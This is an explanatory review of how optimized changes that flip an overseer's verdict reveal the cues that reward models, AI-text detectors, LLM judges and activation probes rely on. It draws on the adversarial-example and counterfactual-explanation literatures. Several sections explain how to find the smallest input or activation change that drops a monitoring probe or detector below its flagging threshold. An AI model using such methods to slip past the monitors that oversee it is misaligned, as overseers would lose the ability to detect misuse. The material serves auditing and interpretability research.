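# What changes optimized to flip an overseer's verdict reveal about what it relies on

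## What does it mean for an overseer to rely on a feature?

An overseer is a machine-learning model that judges something else, usually another model's writing or a user's request to that model. Developers of language models use overseers to score answers during training, rank systems and flag harmful requests. Publishers want them to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a manuscript. The main kinds are reward models, AI-text detectors, LLM judges (language models that grade text) and probes (small classifiers that run on another model's internal activations). Each produces a verdict, normally by comparing a score with a threshold or another score.

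An overseer can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and its score doesn't show why it reached that verdict. A cue is a nameable feature that someone suspects an overseer of using. One way to look for cues is to find the change that most easily reverses a verdict and then inspect what changed. The conclusions such a search can support depend on what it means to "use" or "rely on" a feature, and researchers have meant several things by these terms.

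### How each overseer reaches a verdict

A reward model scores a language model's responses, so that training can push the language model towards higher scores. Developers usually make one by adding a small linear layer to an existing language model. The layer turns the final internal state into a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard training method from the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparisons, which gives the probability that response y₁ wins against y₂ as

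P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other, the loss on one pair is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to both changes nothing. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning until it is compared with the score of another response to the same prompt, and reversing a reward model's verdict means reversing the order of two responses. The loss also has no term for why one response scores higher, so anything that widens the gap in the right direction lowers it, whether that is accuracy or just length and formatting. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and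 colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores do not show which features of a response produced the difference.

AI-text detectors judge one document at a time. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) describes a detector as giving document x a score s(x) between 0 and 1 and returning "machine" when s(x) ≥ τ, for some threshold τ. Some detectors compute the score from statistics of style. Others measure how predictable the text is to a language model, which takes no labelled examples. The strongest are language models fine-tuned on labelled human and machine text. In all of them, a small change can flip the verdict on a document just above τ but not on one far above it, so a flipped verdict partly reflects how close the document's score already was to τ.

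An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to evaluate. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described three set-ups in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The judge may compare two answers and name the better one or declare a tie, grade a single answer, or grade an answer with a reference solution provided. In a pairwise comparison, the verdict is generated text, and there may be no visible score behind it.

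The simplest probes are linear. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the formula: for a text of n tokens (words or word fragments) with activation vectors x₁ to xₙ at one layer, the score is

f = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ,

where w is a vector of learned weights. The probe flags the text when σ(f + b) exceeds τ, with b a learned constant. Because the monitored model computes the activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing to run. This work informed Google DeepMind's deployment of misuse probes in Gemini, with requests for help with cyber-attacks as the test case. Kramár and colleagues also tried a two-stage arrangement in which the probe settles the clear cases and hands the uncertain ones, with scores between two thresholds, to a language model.

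### Shortcuts, and why test accuracy misses them

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the overseer's makers want it to judge. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which applies it to whole decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One of the paper's examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, using signs such as a metal token visible in the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could guess the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital. Text datasets can contain shortcuts too. In a dataset of arguments, the presence of the word "not" was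 enough to pick the correct line of argument more often than chance, and the performance of BERT, a widely used language model, fell to chance once researchers removed such superficial correlations.

Ordinary testing does not catch this, because the test set is usually a random slice of the same data as the training set. Geirhos and colleagues show the problem with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. A random test set has the same layout, so all three rules pass. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where location no longer indicated shape.

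The point holds for any two rules f and g. Their accuracies on a test distribution can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which the rules disagree:

|acc(f) − acc(g)| ≤ Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)].

If the shortcut and the intended feature always occur together in the test data, that share is zero, and collecting more test data of the same kind will not help.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a clear example in probes. In a small game, a language model knows a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials may be tracking either one. Jayabahu compared two such probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one fitted under the system prompt being tested and one carried over from a different prompt. Both had a validation accuracy of 1.000 on held-out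 ally trials. On the same rival trials, one ranked the true bit almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.986 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance), while the other scored 0.080, nearly a perfect reversal.

### Four claims about a feature

An overseer relies on a feature, in the sense that matters for trusting the overseer, if changing that feature alone changes its verdict on inputs it actually receives. The claim that a detector "uses" sentence length could mean that sentence length correlates with the label in the training data, that it can be decoded from the detector's activations, that changing it changes the verdict, or that it affects verdicts on the documents the detector actually receives. Correlation and decodability are not enough to establish reliance in this sense.

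A feature can correlate with a label in a dataset, but models trained on that dataset may differ in whether they rely on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *UNMASK* with classifiers trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is associated with the contradiction label at an odds ratio of 2.86, meaning that the odds of a contradiction are nearly three times as high when the word is present. They had a language model edit suspect patterns out of the text while keeping the logical relation between the sentences, then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. Of ten patterns that correlated with labels, BERT relied on nine. RoBERTa, a closely related model, relied on six, and did not rely on three contradiction patterns that BERT used.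 Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though its odds ratio was 10.01.

Ravuru and Srivastava found a starker result when BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative. They could test five word patterns strongly correlated with the label on one dataset and eight on another, and BERT depended on none of them once the edits preserved the sentiment. They had expected this, since sentiment words correlate with the label by expressing what the task measures. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also distinguish correlation from reliance in AI-text detectors, where line breaks are one suspected cue. They treat a simple classifier that separates human from machine text by formatting as evidence about the data, and say that learning about a detector requires changing its input.

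Decodability is easier to mistake for reliance, because it does concern the inside of the model. Besides using probes as overseers, researchers train them to find out what information a network's activations hold. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested what a probe's success implies. They trained sentence-pair classifiers on only those MNLI pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still recover tense 82.2% of the time from a simple model that represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors. The figure was 82.36% for the same model trained on an ordinary sample of equal size, and guessing gives 50%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a related experiment that used random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 60%, which is still above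 chance. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes more generally that activations can carry leftover information that no later computation uses.

When the overseer is a probe, we must specify whether the probe or the model it reads relies on a feature, because the two can differ. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from the language model Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's activations into thousands of component features, removed small groups of them, and measured the effect on the model's true-or-false answers and the probe's score. Removing features that ranked high both in the probe's weights and in their influence on the model flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing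 random features flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score most, so the probe relies on features that the model mostly does not.

How much an overseer relies on a feature depends on the population of inputs, so changing a feature can flip some verdicts even if that feature rarely matters in use. The order of two answers in an LLM judge's prompt is a convenient example, because one can swap the order without changing the answers. Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of similar answers and asked each judge to compare them twice, once in each order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in about 24%, even though the standard prompt tells the judge to avoid position bias. So order alone could flip the verdicts of these 2023 models. But the answers in each pair were so alike that people sometimes could not tell them apart, and Zheng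 and colleagues found the bias less prominent in some other settings. To learn how often order decides real comparisons, one has to run the swap on real comparisons.

Most features are harder to isolate than word order in a prompt, which makes the word "alone" in the definition hard to satisfy. Ravuru and Srivastava concede that an edit cannot remove one pattern while keeping every other property of the text fixed. When several patterns occurred together, their method removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper bound on what any one of them contributes.

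### Searching for the change that flips the verdict

Researchers can test a cue by editing it only if they have already thought of that cue. The proposal examined here tries to avoid this limitation by using an optimizer to search for changes that flip the verdict. If a detector labels a document x "machine", the optimizer searches for the smallest change δ that brings the score s(x + δ) below the threshold τ. For a reward model, it searches for a small change to the losing response that makes that response win. A change found this way, whether in the input or in internal activations, is called an evasion direction. Researchers then look at what changed and treat it as evidence of which features the overseer uses.

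Geirhos and colleagues describe adversarial attacks, which search for input changes that make a model go wrong, as an "interesting diagnostic tool". They treat a flip that leaves the meaning intact as a sign that something like shortcut learning may be going on. Their caution is warranted, because a successful search proves only that one change, taken as a whole, flips one verdict. It does not show which part of the change caused the flip, or whether inputs in ordinary use ever vary in that way. Image classifiers label some abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty, and an unconstrained search can end up among such patterns.

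For this reason, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, separated forming a hypothesis from testing it. They used optimized images to guess at a link between a visual feature and a class, then tested the guess by pasting one natural photograph into another to see whether the classifier made the predicted mistake.

An optimizer can make its change in three places, which require different access to the overseer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor can also access the weights, activations and gradients. Grey-box access lies between the two.

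The most direct place to make changes is the input itself, its words or pixels. Black-box access is enough for a search that tries many variants and keeps those that move the output. Gradients, which show how the score responds to a small change in each number the model takes in, make the search far more efficient. But they require white-box access, or at least a service that computes them for the auditor. A judge that returns only "A", "B" or "tie" is hard to search with black-box access, because a near miss looks the same as a complete failure. Access to the judge's output probabilities, a common kind of grey-box access, would help.

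A search can also work through a generator, a separate network that turns a list of numbers (a point in its latent space) into an image. The optimizer adjusts those numbers, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce, and the changes are more likely to be ones a person can see and name than scattered pixel noise. The auditor also needs access to the generator's internals, but needs no more access to the overseer than a pixel search requires. The search will miss any cue that the generator can't produce.

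The remaining place is inside the network, where the optimizer adds a vector directly to the activations at some layer. This takes access to weights and activations, and for a probe the activations in question belong to the model it watches. The linear probe shows what such a search delivers. Adding the same vector δ to every token's activation changes the score by w · δ, so if the score stands at a distance d above the level at which the probe would stop flagging the text, the shortest change that gets there is

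δ = −d w / ‖w‖².

For every text, the optimized change to the activations points in the direction opposite to the probe's weights. Those weights describe exactly what the probe computes from the activations, but they don't identify a cue in the text, and there may be no text that would produce the shifted activations.

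## When does a change that flips a verdict also explain it?

Researchers have run adversarial attacks since 2014, mostly to show how easily classifiers fail. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using the same kind of search to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different result. If an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan, the explanation might be that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant learns what to change or dispute without having to understand the model.

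So the result of nearly the same calculation counts as an explanation in one literature and a malfunction in the other. Anyone who wants to use an evasion direction as evidence needs to know what distinguishes the two.

### One optimization under two names

Let f(x) be the score for an input x, t the score at which the verdict changes, and d(x, x′) a measure of how far an altered input x′ lies from x. Wachter and colleagues find x′ by solving

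min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is a penalty for missing the target score, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the original. In practice they keep raising λ, which makes a miss more and more costly, until the score is close enough to t. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the adversarial search as

min over x′: d(x, x′), subject to x′ getting a different verdict from x.

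Here the search requires a flip instead of penalizing the failure to flip, but both searches look for the nearest input on the other side of the threshold. Wachter and colleagues called the smallest change sought by DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, "a counterfactual by a different name".

A very simple detector shows what such a search returns. Suppose it measures two features of a document, a and b, computes the score a + 3b − 2, and flags any document that scores above 0. A document with a = 2 and b = 1 scores 3, so the search has to remove 3 points. As with the linear probe, the shortest change by ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance runs directly against the weights (1, 3), whose squared length is 10:

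δ = −3 × (1, 3) / 10 = (−0.3, −0.9).

The altered document has a = 1.7 and b = 0.1 and scores exactly 0. Most of the change is in b, so b looks responsible for the flag.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when particular methods from the two literatures agree. They assumed that the score is linear, f(x) = w · x + k, at least approximately and near x. Write m = t − f(x) for the gap that the search has to close, and μ for the weight on distance (a small μ does the same job as a large λ above). With squared Euclidean distance, the changes are:

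- Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual: δ = m w / (‖w‖² + μ)
- Carlini and Wagner's attack, when it has to raise the score: δ = c w, where c is a setting of the attack
- DeepFool: δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

All of these changes run along w, so they are split among the features in the same proportions and differ only in length. As μ approaches zero, the counterfactual converges to Carlini and Wagner's example if c = m/‖w‖², and to DeepFool's if t = 0. In the two-feature detector, μ = 1 gives a change of (−0.27, −0.82), which falls slightly short of the threshold, and smaller values of μ bring it closer to (−0.3, −0.9).

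For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the counterfactual and Carlini and Wagner's example can be no further apart than

‖(m/μ)(I − wwᵀ/(μ + ‖w‖²)) − cI‖ · ‖w‖,

where I is the identity matrix. The bound for DeepFool has −f(x)/‖w‖² in place of c. These bounds are loose when μ is small, because m/μ becomes very large even as the changes themselves converge.

They also compared C-CHVAE, an explanation method, with NAE, an attack method. Both search through a generator. They have the same objective if they share a generator and the network that maps inputs into its latent space, and if C-CHVAE doesn't hold protected features such as race fixed. Their results can differ by at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the search radii at which each method succeeded and L is the largest factor by which the generator can stretch a distance.

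Pawelczyk and colleagues' 2021 preprint of the same paper reports experiments on tables of personal data, used to predict income, creditworthiness and whether to grant bail. No result violated a bound. The experiments on the income and bail data also compared how the methods ranked the features by how much each changed. The average rank correlation between an explanation method and an attack was between 0.88 and 1.00 when both worked directly on the input or both used a generator. Between a method that used a generator and one that didn't, it was between 0.57 and 0.86. Using a generator therefore affected the ranking more than whether the method was designed to explain or to attack. But every method in these experiments used Euclidean distance, so their agreement doesn't show whether Euclidean distance picks out the right features.

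### What separates an explanation from an attack

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial examples usually explain so little, and Browne and Swift reject both. The first is that attacks tend to make tiny changes to many variables, where a person would want a large change to a few. But one known attack changes only a single pixel, and its results still explain nothing. The second is that the altered images seem to fall slightly outside the "space of real-images", so they don't describe a possible situation. But other researchers have printed adversarial images and photographed them with cheap cameras, and the photographs still fooled the classifier.

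Browne and Swift think that whether a change explains a verdict depends on what the input's dimensions mean to people. People already reason about features such as income, grades and body-mass index, so describing a change to one is informative even when it reveals a bad reason for the verdict, such as race. The redness of a single pixel has no such meaning. The calculation is the same for both kinds of input, so they conclude that improving it won't turn pixel changes into explanations. That would require finding meaningful quantities inside the network and describing the change in those terms.

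Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two are different objects even before anyone asks what the dimensions mean. Imagine a digit classifier that is always right. Searching for the nearest image to a given 3 that gets a different label might return a 9 that looks very like that 3. This is a perfectly good counterfactual, but the classifier labels it correctly, so it isn't an adversarial example, and for this classifier none exist. Freiesleben therefore defines the two as follows:

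- A counterfactual to x is an input with a different verdict at the minimum possible distance from x.
- An adversarial example to x is an input with a different verdict within some chosen distance ε of x, where that verdict is also wrong.

The definitions differ in their relation to the true label and in how strictly they require the changed input to stay close to the original. Freiesleben considers the first difference more important. An attacker needs the model's new verdict to be wrong, while someone who wants an explanation can use a flip to a correct verdict just as well.

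Freiesleben also disputes that meaningful dimensions can define the difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples, since researchers have built adversarial examples for tables of named features and apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's model has learned from past data that applicants with more pets repay more often, so an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than they own. The verdict is wrong because the applicant's actual circumstances haven't changed, but anyone can understand the change to the application. This is ideal for someone looking for shortcuts, because they can tell from the true label that the flip exposes a fault, and from the altered feature that the fault is the model's reliance on the number of pets.

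An optimizer can't supply the true label for the text it edits. This matters little for an AI-text detector, because the label is who wrote the document, and changing a few words hardly alters that. For a reward model, the label is which response people would prefer, and an edit that makes the losing response win may have improved it, so someone has to read the edited response before calling the flip an error.

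With images, the nearest input that flips the verdict is usually misclassified. Freiesleben explains that realistic images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and that training images from different classes lie far apart. A search for the smallest change that moves an image into another class will therefore probably stop at an input unlike anything in the training data, where the classifier is unreliable. Models of a few named variables have simpler dependencies to learn and often extrapolate better, so the same search more often finds a case that the model gets right.

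An attack doesn't have to make the smallest possible change, and this also matters for diagnosis. In the smallest change that flips a verdict, every altered feature is necessary, because restoring an unnecessary one would give a smaller change that still worked. Freiesleben gives the example of two altered loan applications that both succeed and differ only in the applicant's gender. The one that keeps the original gender is closer to the original application, and only the other would wrongly suggest that gender mattered. An attack may include such unnecessary changes, but an auditor can check for them by restoring the altered features one at a time and seeing whether the original verdict returns.

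### The distance measure decides which feature looks responsible

Even a truly minimal change is minimal only under some measure of distance. Go back to the detector and record a in units ten times larger, as one might switch from counting words to counting tens of words. The same document now has a = 0.2, and the same detector computes 10a + 3b − 2. The smallest Euclidean change becomes

δ = −3 × (10, 3) / 109 ≈ (−0.275, −0.083),

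and a now looks responsible. Nothing about the detector or the document has changed. The table gives each change in the original units, together with the share of the 3-point drop that comes from a. It adds a second measure, the sum of absolute changes (Manhattan distance), which tends to concentrate the change in as few features as possible.

| Distance measure | Change in a | Change in b | Share of the drop from a |
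|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, original units | −0.3 | −0.9 | 10% |
| Euclidean, a in units ten times larger | −2.75 | −0.083 | 92% |
| Manhattan, original units | 0 | −1 | 0% |
| Manhattan, a in units ten times larger | −3 | 0 | 100% |

If the unit for a grows by a factor u, the Euclidean search attributes u²/(u² + 9) of the drop to a. An auditor could therefore get any split between the two features by choosing u.

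Wachter and colleagues encountered this problem with a real network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for a student's prediction to be exactly average. One student, whose prediction was slightly above average, had a grade-point average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. Under plain squared Euclidean distance, the answer was to cut the grade-point average to 1.5 and the exam score only to 38.4. Grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a large change in them added little to the distance. Once the distance accounted for each variable's spread, the grade-point average fell only to 3.0 and the exam score fell to 34.

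Their preferred measure is a Manhattan distance in which each feature's change is divided by its median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature typically varies in the data:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

For a linear score with no limits on the features, this method picks the feature with the largest product of weight and typical variation. That is a sensible way to judge reliance if the auditor computes the variation on inputs the overseer actually receives. The units cancel out in the product, but the result still depends on which population of inputs the auditor uses.

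Limits on the features matter as well. Suppose a and b are counts, which can't go below zero. The change in the table's second row would take a from 2 to −0.75, which is impossible. Setting a to 0, its lowest possible value, leaves a score of 1, and the detector still flags the document. Setting b to 0 brings the score to 0 and flips the verdict. So only b can flip this verdict alone, although a accounted for 92% of the drop in the rescaled search.

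### Why many different changes flip one verdict

Every document on the line a + 3b = 2 is exactly at the detector's threshold. With n features, the boundary is normally a surface of n − 1 dimensions. Each point on it corresponds to a different change that would bring the input to the threshold, and the optimizer returns one of these changes.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call these boundary points flip points. For a network that outputs a probability z(x), a flip point is any input where z = ½, and the one of most interest solves

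min over x̂: ‖x̂ − x‖, subject to z(x̂) = ½.

Several points on the decision boundary may be tied for closest to the input. Because a neural network's boundary can curve in complicated ways, the algorithm also isn't guaranteed to find a closest point. Wachter and colleagues have the same problem, so they start the search from several random points and keep the best answer. They suggest that the other answers can serve as additional explanations.

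The distance to a flip point is itself informative. In one of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's examples, a digit classifier mistook an 8 for a 3 with 98% confidence. The nearest flip point towards 8 was only 0.16 away, and the next nearest, towards 5, was 0.56 away. Most of the network's mistakes lay close to a boundary, even when its confidence was high. But a short distance doesn't show which feature produced the verdict.

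Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's results on census data show how hard it can be to identify a cause from a single flip point. The network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For one person above that line, the closest flip point differed in six features. Capital gains rose from 0 to 625, capital losses fell from 1,902 to 1,862, weekly hours fell from 60 to 59.8, and race, type of employer and marital status also changed. This is a reason to suspect that race mattered, but it doesn't show that changing race alone would have flipped the prediction. They note that one can repeat the search with race or gender held fixed, which begins to separate the features' effects.

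A feature's absence from the change is even weaker evidence. The same law-school network produced counterfactuals that changed race to white for black students below the average but left race alone for white students. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change race can't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves a link between the reasons for a verdict and the changes that flip it. It defines an explanation as a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the verdict, whatever values the other features take. A counterexample is a smallest set that guarantees a different verdict. The theorem is that any explanation and any counterexample give conflicting values to at least one feature.

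Their example is a set of rules for deciding whether to wait for a table at a restaurant. The rules give two explanations for the verdict "wait":

- There are some patrons, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.
- It is the weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price band, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.

There are three counterexamples, each of which guarantees "don't wait":

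- It is not the weekend, and the patrons are not at the level "some".
- The estimated wait is over 60 minutes.
- The patrons are not at the level "some", and the restaurant is in the top price band.

One can derive the explanations from the complete list of counterexamples, because each explanation must conflict with every counterexample. Only a wait of 60 minutes or less conflicts with the second, so every explanation must include it. To conflict with the other two, an explanation can include either "some patrons", which conflicts with both, or the weekend and a lower price, which conflict with one each. These two options give the two explanations above.

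On a weekday evening at an expensive restaurant with some patrons and a wait of up to ten minutes, the verdict is "wait". To find the nearest flip, Ignatiev and colleagues take the counterexample closest to this situation and leave every feature it doesn't specify unchanged. If distance is the number of features changed, changing the level of patrons and raising the wait to over an hour tie as the nearest flips. A distance that also penalized the large increase in waiting time would favour changing the patrons. Neither change involves the day or the price, but on a weekend at a cheaper restaurant, changing the patrons would no longer flip the verdict.

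The duality does make each flip some evidence of what the overseer relies on. A changed input that gets a new verdict must contradict every set of facts that was sufficient for the old one, so each of those sets contains at least one of the changed features. An auditor needs the complete list of counterexamples to recover the sets. Ignatiev and colleagues obtain it with a logical reasoner that can prove which feature values force which verdict. An ordinary optimizer run on a large neural network finds a handful of flips and doesn't prove that the list is complete.

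### What a change must satisfy to count as a diagnosis

A diagnosis is a claim about the overseer, such as "this detector relies on sentence length", and a single flip can only suggest one. To support such a claim, people must first be able to name the change specifically enough that someone else could make the same kind of change to a different input. "Two more pets" meets this requirement, but a list of 3,000 pixel adjustments does not. Investigators can most easily go wrong when naming the change, because people are good at finding a story in whatever the optimizer returns, and the story may leave out the part of the change that flipped the verdict.

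The changed input also has to be plausible, meaning that it resembles something the overseer could receive. Without limits, an optimizer readily produces implausible inputs. In the law-school searches, one student's counterfactual had a grade-point average of −1.6 and another's had 8.4. The search also assigned fractions and negative numbers to race until Wachter and colleagues restricted it to its two recorded values. Simple limits can prevent such values in tabular data, but images and text have no such obvious limits. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, 2023) describes plain adversarial attacks as impractical for explaining classifiers that aren't already robust, which is one reason to make image counterfactuals with a generator.

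Finally, the named change has to predict verdicts on new inputs. In the example, the first document's flip suggests that the detector relies on b. This correctly predicts that removing one unit of b will clear any document that scores between 0 and 3 and has a unit of b to remove. But a document with a = 4 and b = 0 scores 2 and is flagged because of a alone. If most flagged documents are like this one, "it relies on b" describes the detector poorly, even though it was right about the first document. Wachter and colleagues similarly say of discrimination that large-scale statistical analysis is likely to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

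Yousefzadeh and O'Leary collected the changes for a whole dataset and used principal component analysis to find the directions that recurred. For flips from the lower to the higher income class, the main positive features were a master's degree, capital gains and a private-sector job. They also found that people whose country of origin was Mexico were the most likely to have a different country at their closest flip point. In response, they generated new flip points with the country held at Mexico, added them to the training data under the original labels, and trained a new network. Mexico no longer appeared in the ten main directions, and accuracy barely changed.

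That result is encouraging, but the repair was judged with the same kind of search that had raised the suspicion. A more independent test would change only the recorded country for people who were not in the training data, and count how many predictions flipped before and after the repair. As a control, it would compare those counts with the effect of changing an unrelated feature.

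## Do optimized changes expose patterns in the data or accidents of the network?

An attack can make an image classifier label a dog "plane" by adjusting thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. People can't describe such a change in words, so it fails as an explanation, but it may still be evidence about the classifier. Perhaps the adjustments add a faint pattern that is more common in pictures of planes. The classifier would then have learned the pattern from its training data and would probably rely on it for ordinary pictures too. Or perhaps the adjustments exploit an accident of this particular network that hardly ever affects the pictures it normally receives, which would not count as reliance.

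### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Before 2019, researchers tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the high dimension of the input or by statistical flukes in the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed instead that they arise from predictive patterns in the data. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier learns any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. An attack can then work by reversing some of those patterns.

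Write y = +1 or −1 for the true label in a two-class problem. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The definitions are:

- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
- A useful feature is robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change δ: E[min over δ: y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
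- A useful feature is non-robust if no γ ≥ 0 satisfies that condition.

Suppose a feature equals +1 for every picture in one class and −1 for every picture in the other. If the allowed changes can move it by at most 0.2, its worst-case correlation is 0.8, so it is robust. If they can move it by 3, the worst case is −2, so an attack can make it strongly indicate the wrong class.

Non-robust features differ from shortcuts. The metal token that identified the hospital in an X-ray was a shortcut, but it was plainly visible, and a small change to the pixels wouldn't have hidden it. A non-robust feature may predict the label well until someone attacks it.

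To test whether attacks really use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. They trained a standard classifier on correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture, they picked a target class.
3. They altered the picture slightly so that the classifier assigned it to the target class.
4. They labelled the altered picture with the target class, although to a person it still showed the original object.
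5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone, then tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

One version used random targets, and the other used a fixed rule that, for example, gave every dog the label "cat". The fixed rule makes the test harder, because a classifier that learned what dogs look like would label them as cats and fail.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule. Guessing gives 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for training on the original data. The perturbations looked meaningless but contained patterns that helped a new network classify ordinary pictures.

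Attacks often transfer, meaning that a change computed for one network also fools another. The same view suggests that this happens because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-rule pictures. The kinds that learned most from the pictures were also the easiest to fool with attacks made for the original network.

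An evasion direction can therefore expose a feature that the overseer does rely on without giving people a cue they can name. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such features, explanations of it can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

The journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. One possible flaw was that the perturbations contained faint traces of robust, visible features of the target class. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target pictures, so leakage accounts for some of that result. After training on the fixed-rule pictures, it scored only 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh therefore considered the fixed-rule result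 more reliable evidence for non-robust features.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label the 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. On this view, the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, and the new network partly copies the first.

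Ilyas's group answered both in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They argued that copying of this kind works only if the labels carry features that generalize. If the original network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will mislabel some green pictures as frogs, and a new network can learn the association from those mistakes. They also pointed out that copying can't be the full explanation, because mislabelled pictures made for another reply fooled the original network just as well but taught a new one almost nothing useful.

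Nakkiran (2019) made that reply in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He changed the attack so that each step pushed the target network towards the wrong class while pushing ten other networks, trained separately on the same task, back towards the right one. The attack still fooled its target 98.6% of the time. But when he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with this attack, the new network scored 2.5% against the correct labels and 75.9% against the shifted ones, so it had learned the visible objects under their wrong names.

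Even an ordinary attack gave mixed results in this replication. Engstrom and colleagues reported that their networks learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content. Nakkiran found the same when limiting the total size of the perturbation, with 33.2% accuracy on correct labels and 27.3% on shifted ones. When the limit applied to each pixel separately, the result reversed, with 23.7% accuracy on correct labels and 40.4% on shifted ones.

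Accidents can also arise where the data contain no fragile patterns to exploit. Nakkiran made a dataset of all-black and all-white pictures, added slight pixel noise, and mislabeled 10% of them. A simple linear rule separates the two kinds and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 noisy examples, a change of 0.01 flipped its verdict on almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass through the data left it robust, so the weakness came from memorizing the bad labels. This is relevant to reward models because their training labels also contain mistakes and disagreements.

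Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such accidents exist and said they had meant to claim only that removing them wouldn't eliminate adversarial examples. Since attacks can exploit both patterns in the data and accidents of the network, diagnosis depends on how often an ordinary attack finds each.

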